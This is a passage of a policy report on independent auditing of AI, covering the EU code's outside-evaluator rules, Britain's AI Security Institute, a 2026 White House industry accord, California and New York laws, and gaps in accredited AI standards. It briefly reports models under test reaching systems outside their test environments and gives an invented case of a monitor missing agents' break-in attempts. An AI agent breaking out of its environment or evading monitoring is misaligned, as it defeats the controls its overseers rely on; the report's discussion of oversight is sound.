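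To count as qualified, evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, technical skill and experience in testing models, and suitable information security. They must also agree to protect commercial secrets. The Code does not require accreditation or designation by a member state, and the developer decides whether an evaluator meets the criteria.

The exception for failed searches is understandable, because otherwise a shortage of evaluators could block a release. But it leaves a model without outside testing when expertise in a risk is scarce, which may be when an outside opinion is most valuable. How often models go without outside testing will depend largely on whether the Commission's AI Office, which receives developers' reports on their models, questions weak searches.

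These provisions cover the testing of models, not a full audit of the developer. The Code deals with the company's organisation mainly through internal duties, such as assigning responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and providing assurance about risks, as the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains. An internal assurance team can find serious problems, but it is not independent of the company.

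### What government institutes do

Governments also test leading models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, studies what advanced AI can do and how to reduce the risks. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI tests models before release and has found dozens of vulnerabilities. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies. Several use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, which makes it easier for one institute to repeat another's tests.

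Britain's AISI can't compel a developer to hand over a model. In September 2026, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI's access resumed after 17 days.

The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) tests are not certification, because there is no published standard for a model to pass or fail, and AISI does not state that a model conforms to one. If its testers find a way around a model's safeguards, the developer can fix it before release, but finding none means only that these testers did not succeed in the time they had. AISI also does not want to impose requirements on developers. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it offers to help develop practices that could later inform formal standards.

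Cavanaugh and Camilleri would give AISI a role closer to that of a standards body. AISI would help set the requirements for firms that test AI for uses such as critical national infrastructure, and UKAS would then certify the firms that met them (ISO/IEC 17000 calls this accreditation). The government and private customers could use the resulting list when they buy testing.

This would go beyond AISI's current remit and would need a political decision. UKAS would also need assessors who can tell a good evaluation of an advanced model from a poor one. AISI already employs some of the few people in Britain who can, and lending them to UKAS would leave AISI with fewer people to test the models.

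## The White House Accord and American rules on who may audit

Six large technology companies have promised the US government that they will bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Their chiefs and President Trump signed the promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" here means AI. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed an executive order the same day to replace the older term.

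### What the companies signed

The Accord is two pages long, one of which holds the signatures (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The American Presidency Project, an online archive of presidential documents, keeps a copy. The signatories include Elon Musk, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Sundar Pichai for Google. Reports in September listed Musk under xAI, while the White House's December statement names SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

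Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) follows the text closely. Each company commits to "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into technical systems.
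2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone in the other three layers and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Recent incidents prompted the wording about break-ins. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that models under test had reached systems outside the test environment.

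The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but committed to the steps either way.

The Accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with the companies rather than regulate them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Zuckerberg called the Accord "a start" and not the last thing the companies would do (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*, 2026).

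A company that told customers it had an independent auditor when it had none could still face a deception claim under ordinary consumer protection law. But the claim would be hard to win if the company had hired someone to do the audit, because the Accord doesn't define "independent auditor".

### The December dates

The September text had no deadlines. On 3 December, the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. They agreed to the dates below, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

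| What each company agreed to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring in an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and schedule for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

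The last commitment is weaker than the others. The companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

Oddly, the companies will hire their auditors a month before they must have standards for the controls those auditors are supposed to check. Under the ISO/IEC 17000 definition, the requirements must exist before an audit starts. An auditor could use January to prepare, and an experienced one might help the company see that a draft standard is too vague to audit against. But an auditor who helps write the standard will later be judging work that is partly their own.

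The auditor's job also seems to have changed between the two documents. In September it was to assess whether the company's controls work, and in December it was to "monitor model safety", which could mean testing the models themselves. These jobs need different people, since a firm that is good at tracing approvals through company records may have nobody who can draw out a model's dangerous capabilities.

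There is no deadline for starting or finishing an audit. A company that signed a contract with an auditor on 31 December and received the first report in 2028 could still have met every deadline. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that the companies have no deadline for fully implementing the safeguards and face no clear penalty for missing the dates they do have.

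The reports on the December meeting name no auditors. Anthropic may already have an arrangement that counts, since METR's staff have access similar to an employee's and the September text allows an "evaluator" as well as an auditor. Anthropic announced permanent access for outside evaluators more than two weeks before it signed the Accord (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). The third layer may therefore require little of Anthropic beyond what it had already decided to do.

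### What the text leaves open

The Accord does not require auditors to have training, experience, a licence, accreditation or any other qualification, so a company could hire a large accounting firm, a research group or a consultant who has just started in business.

The White House Accord requires the auditor to be "independent" but doesn't define the term. New York City's Local Law 144 rules out anyone with a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The Accord has no similar rule to stop a company from choosing an auditor that it also pays for advice or owns shares in.

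The scope is a little clearer because the controls apply during training as well as deployment, so they presumably cover models the company has not released. But the company decides whether the auditor looks at all of them or only one. Faisal notes that the December statement also refers to "critical areas" without defining them.

The biggest gap is in the criteria. The auditor has to assess whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. If a developer designs a monitor to catch 60 per cent of its agents' attempts to break into other systems, and the monitor does so, the auditor can truthfully report that the control is operating as intended, even though it misses the other 40 per cent. Audits against ISO/IEC 42001 have the same limit.

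The findings go to the board committee, and no company has to show them to the government, customers or the public, even though the Accord's stated purpose is to give customers and the public confidence. A company may need to keep an unfixed security hole private, but it doesn't need to withhold the auditor's name, the scope of the work or the overall conclusion.

### Two companies that keep the same promise

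Alder and Birch are two invented developers. Inside each company, AI agents run a million sessions a month, but the monitoring software covers only 900,000 of them because nobody has connected it to one of the research clusters.

Alder hires three auditors for two weeks, or 30 working days in total. They read the monitoring policy and ask for a list of monitored sessions. They pick 200 from the list, find a complete log for each, and tell the board committee that monitoring is operating as intended. They could have picked 20,000 and still found nothing wrong, because the list leaves out unmonitored sessions.

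Birch hires eight auditors for twelve weeks, a total of 480 working days. They compare the monitoring logs with records of computer use and find the missing 100,000 sessions. They also stage 50 mock break-ins, and the monitor catches 35. Their report to the board committee lists two serious faults.

Both companies have kept their promise, because each hired an outside auditor who assessed its controls and reported to its board. Alder's audit would be at the lowest of the AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, and Birch's would be closer to the second, but the Accord doesn't call for anyone to state a level. If both companies publish the headline result, Alder will look safer, and Birch will have paid 16 times as much for a less favorable result, assuming the same daily rate.

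Birch benefits from paying for its audit, since it can now fix the monitor before an agent does real damage. A company worried about its own agents would want Birch's audit, while one that mainly wants a clean report by a deadline would choose Alder's. An outsider can't tell which kind of company it is dealing with.

### Auditors who want rules for auditors

Some of the most specific criticism of the Accord has come from auditing firms. Avani Desai is chief executive of Schellman, the first firm that AIUC approved to audit against AIUC-1. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), she points out that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with very different rigour.

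In the op-ed, Desai calls for minimum qualifications for assessors, open methods, disclosure of conflicts, independent checks on the quality of the work and, "where appropriate", accreditation. Assessors would disclose their commercial relationships before they start, and their reports would state what they left out as well as what they found. Desai also warns that an expensive process could shut out smaller developers.

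Three days later, Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, called for rules in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). According to the article's summary, a credible audit market protects the public and keeps auditors who do the work properly "from being undercut by those who don't".

Schellman and A-LIGN both sell audits, and Schellman discloses in its op-ed that it provides the accredited services discussed there. Rules on auditors' qualifications would keep out some of their cheaper competitors and might keep out some better ones. METR knows far more than most audit firms about how a model could evade its developer's monitoring, but a rule that counted only conventional audit credentials could exclude it. Desai partly accepts this point, writing that technical evaluators and assurance professionals are both necessary and that neither background qualifies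 a person to assess everything.

Because the firms have an interest in selling audits, the details of any rules they propose deserve close scrutiny, but their complaint shouldn't be dismissed on those grounds, since people with no audits to sell have also made it. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Aswad asks in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) whether even Anthropic's more generous terms for evaluators will produce meaningful oversight.

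Other firms have addressed customers directly. EY, which audited several platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, published advice to directors in November. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link et al., 2026) encourages boards to oversee AI more actively. Boards may well need the advice, because the Accord guarantees the auditor's report only one reader, a committee of directors. To make sense of Alder's audit, the committee would need to ask how the auditor chose the 200 sessions.

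### What California and New York require

State law goes further than the Accord in some ways, but it doesn't require an audit of leading developers either. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual third-party audits under binding rules written by a state agency. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. An early version of its successor, SB 53, would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

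SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the protections against those risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can apparently comply by saying so. Developers choose their own evaluators, and no public body approves them.

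Unlike the Accord, the law requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. If Alder wrote "an outside auditor reviews our monitoring every year" in its framework and then skipped a year, California could take it to court. It could not do so over the same sentence in the Accord. This gives a cautious company a reason to promise less in its framework than it does at the White House. The company can also change its framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

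New York's RAISE Act also relies on published frameworks, which must cover the use of third parties, and lets developers choose their evaluators. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, one day after the Accord's first deadline. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

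### Licensing the verifiers

State senator Jerry McNerney introduced California's SB 813 in 2025 to have the state approve private bodies that would check AI developers. Supporters of this model now usually call these bodies independent verification organisations. In the bill's original version, the attorney general would designate each body after reviewing its plan for assessing risk, and could revoke the designation if the body did poor work.

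The state would have approved auditors without requiring developers to use them, which is almost the reverse of Local Law 144. The incentive for developers was that they could use a certificate as a defence if someone sued over an injury or property damage that their model had caused. California's 2025–26 session is over, and any bill that did not become law in it has to be reintroduced.

| Measure | Is an outside audit required? | Who may do it? | Who approves the auditor? |
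|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Promised, but not by law | An "independent" auditor or evaluator | The company |
| SB 53 (California) | No, only disclosure about third parties | Anyone the developer chooses | Nobody |
| RAISE Act (New York) | No, only disclosure about third parties | Anyone the developer chooses | Nobody |
| SB 813 (California, as introduced) | No, but a certificate gives legal protection | A designated private body | The attorney general |

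The protection from lawsuits is the riskiest part of SB 813. Verifiers would compete for clients, and a lenient one would offer the same legal defence as a strict one, probably with less trouble for the developer. If the attorney general was slow to notice, people injured by a badly checked model could lose their cases because of the verifier's poor work. The attorney general's office would have to scrutinise verifiers carefully before designating them, and it would need staff who could tell Alder's audit from Birch's.

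In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web. The draft would also override some state laws, and Anthropic said it would rewrite that passage because the wording was not precise enough.

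It is reasonable to oppose licences for now, because few people can evaluate a leading model well and a slow licensing office could leave developers with nobody to hire. The government could also refuse a licence to an evaluator whose findings it dislikes. But without a licence or some substitute, developers decide who is competent to judge them. Accreditation by a private body could be that substitute, and it would keep politicians further from the decision. The body would still need a standard for assessing evaluators.

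## Which accredited AI standards exist and why there are few

A standard for assessing evaluators of advanced AI would be one of only a few accredited AI standards. The table groups the main standards by what the auditor examines, called the audit object.

| Audit object | Main standards | Can an assessor get accreditation? | Being written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | ISO/IEC 42001; in Europe, EN 18286 | Yes for ISO/IEC 42001 | A European standard on risk management |
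| AI product | China's GB/T 45654 for generative AI services; no international standard with pass marks | In principle, under ISO/IEC 17065, once a scheme has testable criteria | ISO/IEC 42007 on designing schemes; European standards on bias, accuracy and other subjects |
| Model | ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 on testing, without general pass marks | In principle, under ISO/IEC 17025, for a defined test method | More parts of the ISO/IEC 42119 series |
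| Individual auditor | Competence rules in ISO/IEC 42006 for auditors of AI management systems; nothing general | Yes, under ISO/IEC 17024, to certify people | A British skills framework and code of ethics |

Only ISO/IEC 42001 has a full chain of certifiers and accreditation bodies in several countries, although many AI standards exist. A reseller's catalogue, iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, lists 45 published standards from SC 42, the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI, which first met in April 2018. Many of them define terms, describe methods or give advice, but an auditor needs requirements that a system can fail to meet.

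### Standards for testing and for certification schemes

In November 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an overview of how to test AI systems (ISO, 2025). It adapts an older series on software testing to AI. Testers identify a system's risks and choose tests to match. For example, a tester who identified age bias as a risk in hiring software would split the results by age. But the overview does not specify how large a gap between age groups is too large.

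More parts of the ISO/IEC 42119 series are in development. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC TS 42119-2:2025* (2025) lists parts on verification and validation, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and generative systems that respond to prompts. In January 2026, the verification and validation part was a draft and the red teaming part was at an earlier stage, according to *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), a summary by the certification company SGS. The red teaming part will give guidance on planning and carrying out an attack, according to *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, an entry from the Serbian standards institute (ISS).

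SC 42 and ISO's conformity assessment committee are also jointly writing ISO/IEC 42007, for people who design certification schemes for AI systems. An early version, ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), existed by June 2024. National bodies began voting on the project that July (Genorma's *ISO/IEC AWI 42007*) and on a committee draft in November 2025 (ISS's *ISO/IEC CD 42007*). The enquiry draft followed in August 2026, with German comments due by 3 November (DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007*, 2026).

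ISO describes ISO/IEC 42007 as a "high-level framework and guidance", so its publication will not by itself let anyone certify hiring software. Someone will still have to write the certification criteria, but the document should make them easier to write and the resulting schemes more alike.

### What the United States, Singapore and China have written

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework has four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (work out where a system will be used and whom it could harm), measure (test for those harms) and manage (decide what to do about the results).

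One item under "measure" in NIST's framework is to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. The invented hiring firm would meet this item if it tested its software, found that the software missed half of the qualified applicants over 55, and wrote that down. The framework is a good list of questions for a company to ask itself, but it is a poor basis for a certificate because NIST set no pass or fail requirements.

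Singapore's government launched AI Verify in 2022. It combines a checklist about a company's processes with software the company can run on its own model to measure properties such as fairness and robustness. The company gets a report to show its customers, but no pass mark or certificate. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which the AI Verify Foundation launched in February 2025. The pilot paired assurance firms with organisations that use generative AI to document emerging testing practices. Trying out methods on working systems before standardising them is sensible, though it delays the standard.

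China has gone further in setting numerical thresholds. In February 2024, its cybersecurity standards committee published security requirements for generative AI services. A provider must draw at least 1,000 questions at random from a larger test bank, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer. China then turned the document into a national standard, GB/T 45654, which took effect in November 2025. "GB/T" standards are voluntary, but providers must register many public services with the authorities, and the requirements guide the assessment for registration. A separate standard on labelling AI-generated content is mandatory.

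These rules are specific enough for an auditor to apply, but the provider may assess its own service. A service can pass even if 100 of its 1,000 answers are unacceptable. "Unacceptable" covers discrimination and breaches of privacy as well as content that goes against "core socialist values", so a service could fail for political statements that would be lawful elsewhere.

### What auditors reported in 2022

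People have long complained about the shortage of accredited AI standards. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) made the first broad survey of people who audit AI. They listed 438 people at 189 organisations whose work involved or related to AI audits, interviewed ten leaders in the field and received 152 responses to an anonymous questionnaire. Only 56 of the 152 respondents had taken part in an audit. Most respondents were in the United States, Britain or the EU, and only one auditor replied from each of Africa, Asia and South America.

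Only 7 per cent of auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools, and the head of internal audit at a social media company told the researchers that "there are literally no standards". On the separate question of regulation, 1 per cent of respondents called the existing regulation of AI audits "sufficient", while 75 per cent described it as absent or barely present.

The survey predates ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act and enforcement of New York's hiring law, so its percentages are out of date. Its account of the obstacles auditors face is still useful, because later sources describe many of the same ones.

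### Disagreement about what to audit

The European report *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (iTeh Standards) lists systems, data, design, claims, organisations and persons as possible audit objects. Faveri and colleagues argued in 2024 that it was unclear which of these an AI audit should examine. They wanted a clear link between the object and the risks of using the system.

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) gives the best count of how scattered the research is. It reviews "system integration audits", which examine how an AI model works with other software, people and its surroundings. The aviation industry has done such audits since the 1960s. Of 4,259 documents, 58 met the review's criteria.

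Of the 58 documents, 65.5 per cent proposed an audit method rather than applying an existing one. More than half gave no explicit role to an auditor, and those that used the word often did not state the person's position or qualifications. The documents contained over 28 approaches for assessing 33 qualities. Fewer than 5 per cent referred to an established standard or certification.

That last figure comes from a search in November 2024, when ISO/IEC 42001 was less than a year old. The researchers left out ISO and IEEE standards because these were inaccessible or underdeveloped. The review therefore shows what academics wrote about audits, but not how many standards exist or how commercial auditors work.

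Disagreement about what to audit explains why efforts are scattered, but it explains the shortage of standards less well, because an industry can have standards for several things at once. Aviation has separate requirements for parts, whole aircraft, maintenance firms and pilots. SC 42 wrote a standard for organisations, and accredited certification to it was available within a few years. The committee could have done the same for hiring software if it had known what to measure.

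### Tests that may not predict behaviour in use

A pass mark is useful only if systems that pass cause less harm in use than systems that fail. A kettle handle that gets too hot in a laboratory will also get too hot in a kitchen. Test results are a much weaker guide to harm in use for AI, partly because most tests examine a model on its own. Davis and colleagues cite an earlier count in which more than 57 per cent of measures for responsible AI applied to the model and only 3 per cent to the full system.

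Faults can also arise outside the model. Input data can be in the wrong format, and people can misuse the output, for example when doctors rely on it too much. Faults can also occur where one AI system feeds another, as when a language model summarises patient records for a second model that predicts risk.

Suppose the summariser leaves out important test results for 1 patient in 50, mostly the sickest patients, whose records are longest. A tester who checked 1,000 summaries would report that 98 per cent were complete. Another tester who gave the risk model complete records might find it very accurate. Both results would be correct, but the two systems together would fail many of the sickest patients, and only a test of both together would reveal this.

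Some researchers overlook this difference. One study in the review claimed to audit systems that classify skin cancer but measured only the model's performance. Poor measures also reach the market. A World Privacy Forum report cited by the UK government found that as many as 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

This explanation is well supported for models and products, and it holds even if everyone is willing to act. A committee can write a test in a few months, but learning whether its results predict harm takes longer, because someone has to follow systems in use and compare the harm they do with their earlier scores.

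### Models that change faster than committees

SC 42 approved its project for ISO/IEC 42001 in October 2020 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). ISO and IEC published the standard 38 months later, in December 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT during that period, but the standard remained relevant because it covers how organisations manage AI of any kind.

Standards for testing have taken longer. The committee agreed in April 2022 to put a project on verification and validation to a vote, and the text was still a draft in January 2026. A document on red teaming that listed particular attacks would probably be out of date by publication. Europe's missed deadlines also suggest that standards take a long time to write, although committees there were waiting for a law that was still changing.

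Still, slow drafting can't be the main reason there are so few accredited AI standards. An AI standard needn't name current models, just as a kettle standard doesn't name current kettles. It could specify how to choose a sample, how to report missing data and when to repeat a test, and leave the test questions to an annex or a public list updated every quarter. The owners of AIUC-1 already revise their private standard quarterly. Slow drafting makes it hard to standardise the content of a test, but it is a weaker explanation for the lack of rules on how to run one.

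### Choosing between fair and fair

Some choices in a standard, such as which fairness metric to use, are not technical. Reid Blackman, who ran an AI ethics consultancy, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues, "You can't be fair according to all metrics at the same time."

Suppose 1,000 older and 1,000 younger people apply for jobs, and 200 of the older and 400 of the younger applicants are qualified. In both groups, the software shortlists 80 per cent of the qualified applicants and 10 per cent of the others.

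| | Older applicants | Younger applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people shortlisted | 160 of 200 (80%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| Unqualified people shortlisted | 80 of 800 (10%) | 60 of 600 (10%) |
| All people shortlisted | 240 of 1,000 (24%) | 380 of 1,000 (38%) |
| Share of the shortlist that is qualified | 67% | 84% |

A qualified person has the same chance of being shortlisted in either group, so by that measure the software is fair. But the ratio of the overall selection rates is 24 ÷ 38, or 0.63, far below the 0.8 that American regulators use as a warning sign. An employer might add that an older person on the shortlist is less likely to be qualified. The firm could equalise the overall rates only by shortlisting more unqualified older people or turning away more qualified younger ones.

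The right measure depends on what society wants from hiring and on whether the judgement of who is "qualified" was itself biased, so more testing won't identify it. Faveri and colleagues likewise ask whether a system should pass "at 50%, 80%, 81%, or some other threshold". Even guidance without pass marks can cause a political argument. In July 2025, the White House called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its framework.

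The evidence for this explanation is good, but it is more about who should set measures and pass marks than about whether anyone can. New York chose a measure for its bias audits but no pass mark, and China chose both for chatbots. Technical committees have no mandate to make these choices, so they tend to leave them to each company.

### Auditors, access and demand

The three remaining explanations concern the market for audits. All three are real obstacles, but they limit the number of good audits more than the number of standards.

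British assurance firms have told the UK government that they struggle to find people who understand machine learning, law, governance and standards. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that firms train auditors themselves, because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use. Standards are also hard to staff, because although a committee needs only a few dozen experts to write one, the same people are in demand elsewhere. Adam Leon Smith, for instance, has edited SC 42 documents on bias and on the quality of AI systems, and now also sits on the British consortium trying to create a profession of AI auditors.

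Access is a more serious problem for outsiders. In the 2022 survey, no internal auditor reported lacking access to the data or technical details they needed, but 58 per cent of contracted auditors did, as did half of those without a contract. These last two groups were small, with at most 16 and 11 people. Four years later, Davis and colleagues found that nearly three-quarters of the audits in their review took an internal approach, and only a quarter discussed involving an outside vendor. Companies fear exposing their trade secrets, and some have little documentation to show auditors. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that developers often regard documentation as time-consuming and optional.

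A standard could help auditors get access to AI systems by listing what they must see. Davis and colleagues point out that a joint audit programme for medical devices gives regulators full access to the audited systems, even though device makers have trade secrets too. Poor access is therefore partly a result of having no standard, but it also contributes to the lack of one, because committees can't easily find out whether a test works if companies won't let anybody try it on a real system.

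Weak demand for audits is another reason there are few standards. Auditors in the 2022 survey ranked cost and companies' unwillingness to be audited as their two biggest barriers. Some interviewees said that company lawyers preferred not to know about discrimination that might lead to a lawsuit. Of all respondents, 95 per cent wanted the law to require audits, at least for high-stakes systems, but accrediting auditors was among the three least popular of 13 possible measures.

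Forecasts of demand are not much help because they differ so widely. In *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, BCS, Britain's professional body for IT, repeats a government estimate that the country's AI assurance market could grow nearly nineteenfold, from £1.01 billion in 2024 to £18.8 billion by 2035. In the same announcement, an executive of the trade association techUK speaks of sixfold growth over the next decade.

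### Which explanations hold up

ISO/IEC 42001 succeeded even though models were changing fast, there were few auditors, and there was no general legal duty to buy a certificate. Those three conditions alone therefore can't explain why AI products and models have no equivalent.

A product standard with pass marks has to deal with three other difficulties that ISO/IEC 42001 avoided: measuring how a system behaves, choosing between kinds of fairness, and getting full access to code and data.

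Of these obstacles, unreliable measurement looks like the hardest to remove. A government can choose a fairness measure or order a company to open its files, but it can't make a test predict how an AI system will behave. Value judgements are the next hardest, because no technical committee has the authority to settle them. Limited access matters mostly because it makes systems harder to measure.

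Europe's experience supports this order. The AI Act created a legal duty and the Commission formally asked for standards, which should have solved the problem of demand. The standard on quality management came first, and those on bias and accuracy were still missing when the Act took effect. This comparison covers only a few cases, and the causes overlap too much to measure precisely how much each contributed.

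### Britain's decision to start with people

The British government's 2025 roadmap gives the reasons for its response to the shortage. The government had found 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, with about 12,500 employees, but could not tell how good their work was. Some people already held certificates in AI assurance, but no UKAS-accredited organisation had issued any of them.

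The government compared three ways to improve quality. (It left the certification of AI products outside the scope of the work.)

| Option | What a customer could check | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify or register people | Whether the auditor has the right skills and follows a code of conduct | Helps firms show that they employ competent staff | Needs training courses and an agreed list of skills |
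| Certify processes | Whether a firm's method for, say, a bias audit meets a standard | Makes services more consistent | Slow, expensive and hard to update |
| Accredit firms | Whether UKAS has found the firm competent and impartial | Recognised abroad | Few standards to accredit firms against |

For the second option, certifying processes, officials looked at cybersecurity, where certification under the Common Criteria scheme took six months to a year on average and many firms decided it cost too much. AI assurance firms also tend to combine several methods for each client, so one certificate might cover only part of a job. The government worried more that certifying processes now might "risk inferring consensus where it does not exist".

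Process certification is still far off, as the roadmap's own example shows. BSI sells a service that tests algorithms and data for bias with the help of ISO/IEC 24027, and the government suggested that certification against that document could one day build trust. But ISO/IEC 24027 is a Technical Report, which gives information and contains no requirements, so somebody would first have to write the requirements.

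The government concluded that AI assurance firms' services varied too much to accredit under one set of rules, and that the existing standards were too few and too narrow for accreditation to do much good soon. It chose to start with individual practitioners, through a consortium that would write a code of ethics and a skills framework. These could later lead to professional certification or a register, perhaps starting with auditors because auditing is more mature than other kinds of AI assurance.

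Starting with people was a reasonable first step. A competent person can notice that a test is useless instead of just repeating a certified process, and skills go out of date more slowly than test questions. But two well-trained auditors can still disagree about whether 0.63 is an acceptable ratio, and a code of ethics won't resolve that. Starting with people improves the judgements auditors make where standards are missing, but does little to produce those standards.

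It has not been especially quick either, as the consortium began work in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS leads it, and the other members include UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the Chartered Quality Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists five lines of work for the first year: skills, ethics and registration, access to information, data standards, and the growth of the profession. If the consortium keeps to that schedule, the voluntary code and the skills framework will be ready around June 2027. Meanwhile, UKAS has accredited several certifiers of AI management systems. The option that the government thought less promising has therefore produced results first, though only for the one audit object that already had a standard.

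Other parts of the plan address measurement more directly. The government set aside £11 million for new assurance methods and planned to invite applications in spring 2026. The OECD's policy database listed the fund as active that July (*UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund*, 2026). NPL, which maintains Britain's measurement standards, has also launched a Centre for AI Measurement (Buckley, *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, 2026).

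Buckley calls delivery of the roadmap "well underway". The paper comes from techUK, which is helping to carry out the roadmap and so has an interest in its success, but Buckley still lists a lot of work left to do. Buckley asks regulators to publish shared expectations for the assurance market to work towards, and asks the government to find out where essential services such as energy, water and transport use AI and who is responsible for it.

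## Whether voluntary standards can replace mandatory audits

The shortage of AI standards is also the main argument against making audits compulsory. *Enhancing AI Accountability* (October 2024), from the trade association BSA, makes this argument for the software industry, whose products the audits would cover. BSA does not object to voluntary audits, but it thinks governments should not require audits until there are international consensus standards to audit against.

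### Which should come first

BSA compares AI with finance, where auditors have accounting standards to check against. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal, inspects and disciplines those auditors. BSA finds no standards or oversight as well established for AI, and too few people who understand complex systems well enough to audit them. An outside audit could also expose trade secrets and customers' personal data, and small companies would find it hardest to pay for. BSA would rather have companies' own staff assess the impact of high-risk systems and let regulators request the assessments during investigations.

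The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency, recommended requiring third-party audits for high-risk AI, but acknowledged that the lack of agreed technical standards made audits less useful.

Some of BSA's evidence is now out of date. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers of AI management systems, was a draft when BSA wrote, and accreditation bodies in several countries now use it. A government that required ISO/IEC 42001 certificates could therefore rely on accredited certifiers. BSA's argument is still strong for hiring tools and language models, because no accredited certifiers exist for them.

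Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, propose starting with a law that requires audits of at least some AI systems. An oversight body modelled on the PCAOB would certify the auditors and review their work. It would also have to write many of the standards itself, because few exist. Farley and Lansang expect a virtuous circle in which compulsory audits teach the public what an audit is worth, and companies then want audits from auditors people trust.

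In the main example, an insurer's AI system charges people in some parts of town too much. An auditor with access to the system finds that it relies on old data from a time when those areas had many young drivers and more accidents. The customers could see only their own premiums and would probably never have found the cause.

To encourage companies to be open with auditors, Farley and Lansang suggest suspending a company's liability after a failed audit while it fixes the system. This could be expensive for the people harmed. If an insurer overcharged 10,000 drivers by $30 a month and took six months to fix the fault, the drivers would lose $1.8 million. Delaying their claims would be fairer than cancelling them, and would still give the insurer time to fix the system before facing them.

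BSA and its opponents disagree mostly about whether standards or mandates should come first, and there is evidence for both sides. Europe passed a law first, which led to a standard on quality management, but most of the other standards were late and legislators had to postpone the law's duties. New York also passed its law on hiring software first, and auditors differed in how they calculated even the one measure it defines. A mandate can get a committee to start work on a standard, but the committee can't standardize a measurement that nobody knows how to make. Without a mandate, though, companies have less reason to help write a standard, since they may never have to meet it.

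### A standing board for audit standards

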